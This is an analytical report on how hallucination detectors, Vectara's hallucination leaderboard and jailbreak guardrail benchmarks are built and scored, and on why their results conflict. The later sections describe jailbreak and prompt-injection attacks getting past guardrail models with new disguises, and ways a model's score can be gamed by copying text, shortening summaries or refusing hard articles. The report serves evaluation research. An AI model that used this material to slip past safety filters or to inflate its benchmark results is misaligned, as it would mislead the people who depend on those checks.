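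The answers certainly differ between OpenHalDet and PARALLAX. In OpenHalDet, the backbone writes the answer that the detector examines. PARALLAX uses RAGTruth's human labels, which were made for other models' responses and released before Llama-3.3-70B, so its hidden states apparently come from Llama reading another model's text. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination benchmarks, warn that this changes what a detector measures. Token probabilities normally have to come from the model that wrote the text. If they come from a different model, they measure how unlikely the wording is under that model, not how uncertain the original model was.

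Probes may work better than token probabilities when the model reads answers it didn't generate. Belikova and Rykov list them among the methods that can work through a separate reader, and SAPLMA began as a way to classify statements that the model had only read. Reading another model's answers is therefore a good explanation for the poor result from token probabilities, but a weaker one for SAPLMA's.

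The two datasets also differ in how they were labeled. RAGTruth's annotators marked the unsupported passages in each response and distinguished evident errors from subtle ones, so one small invention in a long, mostly accurate response can count as a hallucination. In OpenHalDet, GPT-4o-mini acts as the judge and gives each answer a single label based on reference answers, so it could easily miss such a detail. If so, the OpenHalDet test contains more of the blatant errors that are easy to detect. The judge's mistakes might also raise the probes' scores, because Li and colleagues train and test the probes on the judge's labels, which rewards a probe for learning to repeat those mistakes. They caution that their labels are not a substitute for human verdicts on whether an answer is true.

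Human labels also have problems, at least when the task is to mark the exact words that are wrong. Belikova and Rykov took 154 texts that several people had annotated and scored each person's markings against everything the others had marked. The average was 0.07 under a rule that requires identical boundaries, 0.57 under one that counts shared characters, and 0.75 under their own rule, which accepts any marking that falls inside the reference. They point out that their rule is easy to exploit, because marking a single character in each passage earns a perfect score. These problems don't directly affect RAGTruth when a study only measures whether a whole response contains an error, but they do mean that "F1 on RAGTruth" can refer to several quite different results.

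OpenHalDet also differs in using the test answers to set the direction of each detector's score, and no AUROC in its tables is below 0.50. A detector with an AUROC of 0.39 ranks answers backwards, and reversing its scores gives 0.61. Under this rule, PARALLAX's results would apparently have risen from 0.39 to 0.61 for PRISM and from 0.46 to 0.54 for SAPLMA, which closes only a small part of the gap.

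The rule inflates weak detectors' scores, especially on small tests. OpenHalDet has only 33 test answers from Llama-3.2-3B on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, so a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59 there instead of 0.50. In *HalluScan*, which tested 600 answers from small models, three of six detectors scored backward, giving higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones. A company can reverse such a detector's scores only if it has labelled answers that reveal the problem.

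The evidence doesn't establish that either study's RAGTruth results are right. PARALLAX uses human labels, but its tables are contradictory and its test is small. OpenHalDet has consistent tables and tests four backbones, but a model produced its labels. Neither paper reports running its version of SAPLMA on the other's answers and labels, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of the gap comes from the code.

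### One name, several programs

The code could still matter a good deal for SAPLMA, because researchers use the name for several different programs. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of where language models get their knowledge, and *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) each have their own version:

| Version of SAPLMA | Classifier | Hidden states used |
| --- | --- | --- |
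| Azaria and Mitchell's original | Neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units | One layer at a time, with five tried between the 16th and the 32nd |
| PARALLAX | Logistic regression | The final token, at a layer chosen by cross-validation |
| OpenHalDet | Neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units | The last layer that the software saved, by default |
| *LUMOS* | A "lightweight classifier" | The final token, at the layer with the best AUROC on development data |
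| *Streaming Hallucination Detection* | Neural network | An average over all the tokens |

SAPLMA originally stood for "Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations", but *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* expands it as "Self-Awareness Probe for Large Model Activations". *LUMOS* tests the probe on a different task. It gives the probe a question with each of four possible answers in turn and counts how often the correct answer gets the highest score.

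Most of these changes are reasonable. For instance, a logistic regression is less likely than a neural network to overfit 400 training examples, and the final token is a natural place to check whether a short statement is true. The final token is a less obvious choice for a long response with one false sentence in the middle, because the signal from that sentence may have weakened by the end. That might be one reason why PARALLAX's version did well on HaluBench and badly on RAGTruth, though nobody has tested this.

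PRISM is a more worrying case. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe it in one place as combining signals through cross-attention, a way for one part of a network to draw on another, and in another as using a prompt about truth. Only the prompt matches the method in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. Their reference list also gives PRISM a different title and different authors, and lists the real first author's given name, Fujie, as a surname. The wrong citation doesn't prove that the code is wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the 0.39 as a measure of the published method.

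OpenHalDet changes some detectors in ways that favour them. The semantic entropy probe was designed to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so it needed no true/false labels. OpenHalDet trains both the probe and MIND directly on hallucination labels, yet one of its summary tables still lists MIND as unsupervised. PARALLAX trains MIND on labels derived from the model's uncertainty. This difference could explain much of the gap between MIND's TruthfulQA scores of 0.53 in PARALLAX and 0.83 in OpenHalDet. The lower score is probably more relevant to a reader who wants a detector that needs no labels.

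Results for semantic entropy also conflict. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al.) and OpenHalDet (Li et al.) both test it on TriviaQA, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B and labels from GPT-4o-mini. Semantic entropy scores 0.83 against perplexity's 0.79 in the first study, but 0.71 against 0.91 in the second. *The Illusion of Progress* uses ten samples and counts refusals as hallucinations, while OpenHalDet uses five and leaves refusals out. Li and colleagues also replaced the model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, because the usual one would not run on their system.

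Another possible cause is that OpenHalDet weights each sample in proportion to the exponential of its log-likelihood. If the log-likelihood is summed over all the tokens, two long answers can easily differ by 10, which gives the likelier one about 22,000 times the weight of the other. A single sample would then dominate, and the entropy would be close to zero even if the other samples disagreed with it. This explanation fits the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with long worked answers, where semantic entropy scores between 0.50 and 0.55 with all four backbones.

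## Vectara's hallucination leaderboard: a detector that ranks language models

The version of a detector also matters when a leaderboard ranks language models. Vectara's hallucination leaderboard ranks models by how often they add unsupported claims when summarising a text. It relies on a single detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), to find those claims. Vectara makes HHEM and sells it as part of a service that answers questions from a customer's own documents.

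### From article to rank

Vectara gives each model the same articles and tells it to summarise them using only the information in the text. HHEM compares every summary with its article and returns a score from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

The August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* explains why the company tests summaries instead of general knowledge. A summary has a source to check it against, while an answer to an open question is hard to check because nobody outside a lab knows exactly what a model learned in training. Summarising also resembles what a model does in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where it answers from documents found by a search.

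### A new judge, then new articles

The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) gives their median length as about 217 words. Vectara scored only the 831 documents that no model refused to summarise, and it published the documents and the summaries.

In 2024 the company replaced the original detector, HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example of a mistake that the new detector corrected. A summary of a text about the film *Boyhood* named the director and writers, whom the text didn't mention. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary 0.98, and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26.

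The change of judge also changed the scores. The first column here comes from the November 2023 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, and the second from August 2025:

| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |

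For the first four models, the average summary length and the share of documents answered are identical in both editions, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the same summaries. Llama 2 7B's hallucination rate doubled and it fell behind the 13B version, although neither model appears to have generated new summaries.

By 2025 the best models had similar hallucination rates. On 831 documents, the gap between first place (0.6%) and tenth (1.3%) was about six summaries, which could easily be due to chance. Late that year Vectara switched to 7,731 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, Vectara has not published the articles because it wants to stop developers from fitting their models to the test, but this also prevents outsiders from reproducing the results.

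The new articles rearranged the table. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had been 44th with a rate of 2.9%, and it came first with 3.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had been slightly ahead of it at 2.4%, and now had a rate above 10%. GPT-5, which had scored between 1.4% and 4.9% depending on how much reasoning it did, also went above 10%. (Vectara left out older models that it thought few people still used, which accounts for some of Flash-Lite's rise but not for the reversal with gpt-oss-120b.)

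Vectara attributes the higher rates to harder material, and its results show more hallucinations on long and complex articles. But it changed the prompt at the same time, and it switched the judge to HHEM-2.3 sometime between August 2025 and May 2026. The published figures don't separate the effects of these three changes.

### The open and commercial versions of HHEM

Anyone can download HHEM-2.1-Open, but the leaderboard uses the commercial version. Tamber and colleagues describe it as using the open one, which the leaderboard's page contradicts. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.1-Open with the commercial HHEM-2.3 on summaries from RAGTruth, grouped by source length. In every group, the commercial version caught at least 75.8% of the hallucinated summaries and the open version caught at most 37.7%, even though the open version's training data included part of RAGTruth.

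Vectara has an interest in making the paid product look better. But if these numbers are roughly right, a researcher who checked the leaderboard with the free version would miss most of the hallucinations. It is also unclear how well HHEM-2.3 handles the longest new articles. The comparison groups its sources by length, but its highest cutoff is 4,608 characters, and 32,000 tokens of English is over 100,000 characters.

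### FaithBench: human labels for the hard cases

Much of the evidence about HHEM's mistakes comes from Vectara's own researchers, working with several universities. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) started from the leaderboard's summaries and picked passages on which five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open, often disagreed. Eleven annotators then checked 660 summaries, one by each of ten models for every passage.

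The annotators distinguished three kinds of hallucination. An "unwanted" one contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither in it nor known to be true. A "benign" one adds something true or reasonable that the passage doesn't support, and a "questionable" one could be judged either way. Working alone, even experts sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict. After discussion, their agreement on the clear cases reached 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

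The detectors did badly on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of good ones that it passes. Guessing gives 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, its open version 51.4%, and the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, 57.7%. Low scores were likely because the team chose passages on which detectors disagreed, and whenever two detectors disagree, one of them must be wrong. On three less selective datasets, Tamber and colleagues found that HHEM-2.1-Open had a balanced accuracy of between 64% and 77%.

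FaithBench also makes it possible to compare the leaderboard's order with a human one:

| Model | Unwanted hallucinations, human labels | Leaderboard rank among the ten, as given in 2024 | Leaderboard rate, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 1 | 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% | 2 | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% | 3 | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 6 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% | 4 | 6.6% |
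| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 5 | 5.4% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 63.9% | 8 | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% | 10 | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5% | 7 | 2.8% |
| Command-R | 73.8% | 9 | 4.9% |

Bao and colleagues wrote that the leaderboard's ranking generally agreed with the annotators', and in their table only 5 of the 45 pairs of models are in the opposite order. With the leaderboard's August 2025 rates, 16 pairs are, compared with about 22 if the order were random. The clearest disagreement is over Qwen2.5-7B, which has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard and the second-highest according to the annotators. Neither team explains why the leaderboard's order changed so much.

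HHEM may not account for all 16. The annotators read only hard passages, while the leaderboard also covered easy ones, and Qwen2.5-7B may do well on those.

### FaithJudge: a judge with worked examples

Tamber and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FaithBench, tried to build a better judge, called FaithJudge. It uses OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, to decide whether a new summary of an article contains a hallucination. The prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article and the errors that people marked in them.

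The team tested FaithJudge by giving it nine labelled summaries of a FaithBench article and asking it to judge the tenth. It caught 322 of the 396 unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 good summaries, a balanced accuracy of 84%. Without the examples, o3-mini scored at most 69%. The 84% excludes borderline cases. When the team counted benign and questionable summaries as hallucinations, balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

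FaithJudge ordered six pairs of the ten models differently from the human ranking, against 16 pairs for the HHEM leaderboard. The comparison gave FaithJudge an advantage, because it judged the same articles as the annotators and had their notes on the other summaries. FaithJudge's main limitation is that it needs such notes, so Vectara couldn't use it on the 7,731 new articles without first paying people to label several summaries of each.

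The team also used FaithJudge to rank newer models on summaries, question answering and writing business descriptions from structured data. The top six of the 12 models in the paper's table are the same six that HHEM rated best among those 12 in August 2025, though in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first under FaithJudge, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks first under HHEM. The hallucination rates differ much more than the rankings. GPT-4o's rate is 15.9% under FaithJudge and 1.5% under HHEM, partly because FaithJudge's test leaves out the sources on which no model had made a mistake.

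Llama-3.1-8B ranks last in FaithJudge's table, mainly because it hallucinated in 77 of 150 business descriptions. On the FaithBench articles, it ties with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.3-70B, so the overall rank would mislead someone who only needs news summaries.

### How a model could gain or lose places

The change from HHEM-1.0 to HHEM-2.1 showed that a judge's mistakes can reorder the leaderboard. These mistakes matter most when real hallucinations are rare, because false alarms can then outnumber them. Suppose that model A hallucinates in 1% of its summaries and model B in 2%, and that the judge catches 75% of these hallucinations. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of A's good summaries, perhaps because of an unusual style, and 1% of B's. The leaderboard will then show 2.7% for A and 2.5% for B, ranking B higher even though it hallucinates twice as often.

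Changing the judge may affect models' measured hallucination rates more than their ranking. Tamber and colleagues had three language models use the FaithJudge method to judge their own and each other's responses, 511 from each model. The count of hallucinations in o3-mini's responses was 29, 64 or 94, depending on the judge. The ranking barely changed, and no model ranked itself higher than both of the others ranked it.

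A model can also lower its hallucination rate without becoming more useful. An early critique, ThePrompt's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, pointed out that a model could avoid mistakes by copying parts of the article, and Tamber and colleagues accept this. The prompt now limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, so a model can't copy the whole article but can still copy a few sentences. The table doesn't measure whether a summary includes the important points.

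Writing shorter summaries should also lower a model's hallucination rate. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a summary with five claims has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, and one with ten has a 9.6% chance. The leaderboard reports average summary length, so readers can look for this effect, but it doesn't adjust the rates for length. Short summaries don't guarantee a low rate, however. Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, averaged only 21 words and still had a rate of 18.3%.

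A third way a model can improve its score is by refusing to summarise hard articles, because its rate now covers only the articles it summarised. The original version excluded a document for every model if any model refused it. Vectara acknowledges the problem, reports the answer rate, and limited its late-2025 chart of the top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time. Even with that limit, a model that would hallucinate on 10% of the articles could lower its rate to 5.3% by refusing 5% of them, though only if it would have got every refused article wrong.

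AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, treats refusals differently because it tests a model's factual knowledge and whether the model declines questions it can't answer correctly. According to CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), it rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise "I don't know". A score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 20 scores 20, while one that gets 55 right and 45 wrong scores 10. A model could do well on this test and still distort the documents it summarises, or the reverse, so "lowest hallucination rate" means little unless the test is named.

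Rankings based on similar skills can also disagree. Galileo, which also sells AI evaluation tools, tested 22 models on answering from retrieved documents, according to *Models Ranked for Hallucinations*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the top proprietary model in Galileo's index, but it ranked sixth on Vectara's leaderboard among the ten models included in FaithBench.

### What the leaderboard helped to promote

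Companies have used the table to advertise language models. Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?*, which Vectara published first, announced that Intel's Neural-Chat 7B ranked highest with a hallucination rate of 2.8%, ahead of the far larger GPT-4 at 3%. On 831 documents, that lead is about two summaries. Under HHEM-2.1 the order reversed, with Neural-Chat at 2.6% and GPT-4 at 1.8%. The two companies also promoted each other. In *Vectara*, a testimonial on Intel's site, Vectara's chief technology officer praises both Neural-Chat and HHEM.

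Vectara also enters its own products. *Introducing Mockingbird 2* advertises a hallucination rate of 0.9% for the company's language model combined with its corrector, behind only three much larger models. Vectara built the model, the corrector and the judge, so they may share weaknesses that an outside judge would detect.

Journalists have repeated the rates too. In a story about the launch of Vectara's corrector, SiliconANGLE (2025) cited rates of 14.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 2.4% for OpenAI's o1 as evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. DEV.co recommends using the table to choose which model to buy. All this shows that the rankings reached potential buyers, but none of it is an example of a buyer choosing a model because of its rank.

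The evidence that people adopted HHEM itself is mostly download counts. Intel reported 120,000 downloads of the open version in the months after its launch. Vectara's *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM* reported two million by autumn 2024, half of them in September, and Tamber and colleagues reported 3.5 million in 2025. Vectara took the September jump as a sign that companies were putting RAG into production. But a few automated systems downloading the file repeatedly could also have caused it, since a download count doesn't show how many people use a detector. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists HHEM.

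A high rank couldn't have caused the downloads either, because the leaderboard doesn't compare HHEM with other detectors. The leaderboard may have made HHEM famous, but the open version also has practical advantages. It is free, and Vectara says it can check about 2,000 tokens in under 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor. HHEM-2.1-Open is also much smaller than Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 110 million parameters against seven billion, though its average balanced accuracy was lower in the comparison by Tamber and colleagues (65.8% against 73.5%).

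## Jailbreak detection: scores on public prompts and on new ones

Vectara keeps its newer articles private so that developers can't train on them, but most tests of jailbreak detection are public. A guardrail model that scores well on these tests may therefore do worse on prompts it has never seen. Two studies of this problem seem to contradict each other. In one, the top model's accuracy fell by 57 points on new prompts. In the other, removing test prompts that resembled the training data barely changed a model's score.

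### What the public tests contain

Much of this research uses the same set of prompts, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). *JailbreakBench* contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories, 45 of them from older datasets. Each request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, one asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks about businesses that have misused charitable donations. A guardrail model that only reacts to alarming words will flag both.

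These are plain requests with no jailbreak applied. JailbreakBench stores jailbreaks separately, and its leaderboard ranks attacks and defences by how often the attacks succeed. The leaderboard was not designed to rank guardrail models as classifiers.

Which defence works better depends on the attack. With the language model Vicuna, a filter for improbable text cut one attack's success rate from 80% to 3%, while a defence called Erase-and-Check cut it to 17%. The filter left another attack's success rate unchanged at 90%, while Erase-and-Check cut it to 1%. Chao and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence may succeed more often than these figures show. They also promise to flag any defence that leads to refusals on more than 90% of the harmless requests, a very lenient limit.

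To test a guardrail model, researchers usually give it labelled prompts and count how many it classifies correctly. They combine JailbreakBench's requests with jailbreaks posted online and ordinary questions. Some test sets contain only attacks, so a program that flags everything gets a perfect score on them.

Developers also train on public prompts. Chao and colleagues released their collection of jailbreaks partly for that purpose. Such training may make models safer, but it spoils the prompts as a test. Protect AI lists a public jailbreak collection among the datasets for its popular classifier, *deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*. Another developer, astoreyai, fine-tuned that classifier on a public set "for improved recall on this benchmark" and reports that its F1 there rose from 53.7% to 89.1% (*NSPL DeBERTa Prompt Injection Detector v1*). Keeping some tests private can limit the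 problem, and the nonprofit FAR.AI does this in a newer ranking of frontier models' safeguards (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

### A 57-point drop

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. These are the results for the nine models in the comparison, in percent:

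| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap in points | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 83–85 | 37–44 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8 | 24.1 | 40.6 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
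| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B (IBM) | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5 | 29.7 | 27.8 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 21–22 | 19–27 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B (IBM) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 49–51 | 46–53 |

The estimates in the last two columns follow from the paper's other totals. They are ranges because the paper doesn't say how each model did on the ten harmless prompts in the new set. (The paper's list of sources includes 100 more harmless prompts than its totals do. The estimates use the totals.)

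These columns are needed because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A program that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a 32-point gap that has nothing to do with the prompts being new. Llama Guard 3 8B comes close to letting everything through. It catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its 26-point gap comes almost entirely from the mix. Qwen3Guard's detection rate on harmful prompts falls by more than 50 points from the public set to the new one, so the mix alone does not explain its gap.

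Young recommends judging guardrail models mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that the two with the smallest gaps between their scores on public and new prompts may be better choices for deployment. But a small gap doesn't show that a model is accurate, since random guessing would score about the same on both sets. Both of these models are right only about 50–60% of the time on either set.

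Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy also depends partly on output format. It let through 12.5% of the harmful prompts but was credited with catching only 49.9%. For the other 38%, the scoring program apparently couldn't read its output as a verdict. Sometimes the model answered the harmful request instead of classifying it. A deployed system that blocked every prompt without a clear verdict would have stopped 87.5% of the harmful prompts, more than Qwen3Guard's 82.0%, but it would also have blocked about a third of the harmless ones.

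The instructions given to a guardrail model can matter as much as the choice of model. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates. It would have ranked eighth of the ten models at the lowest accuracy and fourth at the highest.

### Contamination or a different kind of prompt

Young suggests that contamination may explain the drop but accepts that the study can't prove it. JailbreakBench's requests are openly harmful, while most of the new prompts present a request as ordinary business or research, so the models could have failed on the new prompts without having memorised anything.

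Some of the labels are debatable too. One printed example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access). Someone who trains office staff might ask that. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guardrail model's developer may label some prompts differently. Qwen3Guard may have lost points because it has a middle label, "controversial", and the paper's description of the scoring mentions only safe and unsafe verdicts.

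Even among public prompts, the error rate varied widely with the kind of prompt. Averaged over the models, it was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's categories, but 57% on jailbreaks that people had posted online in 2022 and 2023, before JailbreakBench was released. On five groups of new prompts, the error rates were between 77% and 97%.

A fairer test of contamination would use new prompts in the same style as the public ones. If accuracy still dropped sharply, memorisation would be a much better explanation.

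*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) takes a related approach, training classifiers on some datasets and testing them on a whole dataset they haven't seen. A later paper reports that, compared with this approach, the usual method of splitting each dataset into training and test prompts inflates AUROC by up to 8.4 points. Some of that inflation could come from classifiers recognising a dataset's style, since 11 of the 17 datasets in the main test contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier can then get the label right without understanding the prompt. AUROC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but 8.4 points is much smaller than 57.

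### From a perfect score to zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. They tested Protect AI's classifier on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, and its F1 was 1.000. On JailbreakBench's 200 harmful and harmless requests, its F1 was 0.000. They treat this as evidence of memorisation and "a complete failure to generalize".

A simpler explanation is that the second test was the wrong one for this classifier. Protect AI built it to detect prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions into a prompt to override those of the application's developer. The *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* warns that the classifier "does not detect jailbreak attacks". JailbreakBench's requests contain neither jailbreaks nor injected instructions. A classifier for injected instructions should not flag them, and this one flagged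 none of the harmful requests and only 1% of the harmless ones.

The first test is also weak evidence of memorisation. The 50 prompts were private, so the classifier could have seen similar public attacks but not the prompts themselves. Nearly half of JailbreakBench's requests came from older datasets, so not all of them were new.

The zero must come from a single threshold, although Neves and colleagues describe it as the classifier's best F1 at any threshold. Half of the requests are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag everything would give an F1 of 0.667. The classifier's AUROC of 0.600 shows that it does tend to score harmful requests slightly higher than harmless ones.

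GuardNet, the team's own detector, had an F1 of 0.77 on the 50 private prompts at the default threshold, and 0.92 after a search for the threshold that worked best on them. On JailbreakBench, its best F1 was 0.714, with false alarms on 53% of the harmless requests. Flagging everything would give an F1 only a little lower. Two general-purpose language models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.828 and 0.807.

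### Removing the overlapping prompts

Someone with access to the training data can look for contamination directly. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) searched their own guardrail model's training data for the prompts and replies in their tests. They had tried to remove such overlap when they built the training set, but still found it in 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, an English test. The figures were 27.1% for a Russian prompt-injection test and 10.0% for the attack prompts in the S-Eval benchmark.

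Removing the contaminated S-Eval prompts lowered recall only from 0.806 to 0.784. That seems reassuring, but those prompts were all of one attack type, and the model had caught 99.6% of them. The average before removal is simply

0.1 × 0.996 + 0.9 × 0.784 ≈ 0.805

so recall would have fallen just as much if the model had caught these attacks because they were easy. The small drop limits how much this type of attack can have inflated the total, but it doesn't show whether the model had memorised it.

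The results on Aegis-2.0 are more informative. Removing 199 exact copies left F1 almost unchanged at 0.823. F1 fell to 0.809 under the strictest rule, which removed about a fifth of the prompts. Memorised wording evidently added very little to this score.

The search couldn't detect translations. It found only 0.07% overlap for the English version of the prompt-injection test, although that version contained the same attacks as the Russian one. It could also miss examples that share few exact phrases with the test but may still teach a model the benchmark's general style. Oblakov and colleagues could search only their own training data, so they couldn't correct their rivals' scores.

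Their paper also has evidence against a general collapse on new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest F1 (0.89) of the 15 models in their main comparison on Russian requests that the team had altered to make them harder to recognise. The team has not published these requests, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on them. It missed about 15% of the harmful ones, compared with roughly two-thirds of Young's new harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard can therefore handle at least some unfamiliar prompts, and the kind of prompt probably explains more of the 57-point drop than memorisation does.

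Testing on new material can also reveal false alarms. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian conversations until their model was final. The model caught 91% of the attacks, about the same share as in earlier Russian tests. But when it judged the assistant's replies, it flagged 40 of the 71 harmless ones. That is 56%, compared with 4% and 19% on two sets used during development. The conversations came from attempted jailbreaks, so these replies may have been unusually hard to judge. Young's new set has only ten harmless prompts, so it could reveal little about false alarms.

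A model can also rank higher when its developers' own tests are included. HiveTraceGuard-Pro came third of 35 guardrail models over 19 groups of tests, three of which its developers had assembled. Without those three groups, it came fifth. The paper reports both results.

New prompts can also get past detectors outside benchmarks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail model from the company Sangfor, trained partly on samples from public safety benchmarks. Between April and June 2026, several threats got past it in live use. The team studied six of them, three that used new disguises and three that involved kinds of harmful content the model hadn't learned to block. Because the team selected only failures, these cases don't show how often the model failed.

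### Six judges of the same replies

Tables of attacks and defences need a judge to decide whether each reply really gave harmful help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 replies. JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each, matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. StrongReject, which checks for refusals and then grades the other replies on how specific and convincing they are, matched on 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench's classifier came third, with 88.3% on the first set.

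JailbreakBench's judge gives one overall verdict and did noticeably worse, with 85.5% agreement on the second set. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successful jailbreaks, so even a program that called every attack a failure would still have agreed with people 78% of the time.

The judges kept roughly the same order on both sets. In 2024, however, Chao and colleagues found the reverse order for two of them, with JailbreakBench's judge agreeing with people on 90.7% of cases and HarmBench's on only 78.3%. Their test included 100 harmless examples that resembled harmful ones, and HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged many of them. Mu also ran JailbreakBench's instructions on a different language model. Either difference could explain the reversal.

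Mu didn't re-rank attacks, defences or models under each judge, so the study doesn't show whether changing the judge would reorder a leaderboard, but its results give some idea of when it might. The results on the second set imply that JailbreakBench's judge correctly classified 55 of the 73 successful attacks and misclassified 30 of the 257 failures as successes. It would therefore report 85 successes, a rate of 25.8% instead of the true 22.1%. JADES would report 77, or 23.3%.

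If JailbreakBench's judge made mistakes at the same rates on every attack, the measured success rates would be closer together than the true ones but in the same order. As with Vectara's detector, the order can change if the judge makes more mistakes on some attacks than on others. Checking whether a leaderboard's order is reliable would require the judge's error rates for each attack.

### Safety, cost and usefulness in one score

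A guardrail model that catches more attacks may also be slower or block more harmless requests. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of guardrails, combined these considerations in a single ranking. They tested 13 guardrail setups against nine attacks on the language model Llama-3-8B, using five measures:

- the share of attacks that succeeded
- the share of attacks that the guardrail let through
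- added delay
- added memory use
- false alarms on harmless requests that sound harmful

They rescaled each measure so that the best setup scored 1 and the worst 0, then averaged the five. Some of the results were:

| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks let through | Combined score | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Llama Guard, checking replies | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0.79 | 2 |
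| WildGuard, checking replies | 15.8% | 15.8% | 0.78 | 4 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 0.62 | 9 |
| GuardReasoner, checking replies | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.57 | 11 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 0.51 | 13 |

Prompt Guard came first although it let most attacks through. It is small and fast, and Llama-3-8B refused many of the harmful requests that it missed. It stopped every attack in two of the nine groups but let through at least 94% in five others. GuardReasoner reasons step by step before it gives a verdict. When it checked prompts, fewer attacks succeeded than with any other setup, but it came last because it was slow and used a lot of memory.

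Delay and memory make up two-fifths of the weight in the combined score. Without them, GuardReasoner, when used to check replies, would rise from 11th place to first, and Prompt Guard would fall from first to seventh. That ranking is more relevant to a company with plenty of computing power.

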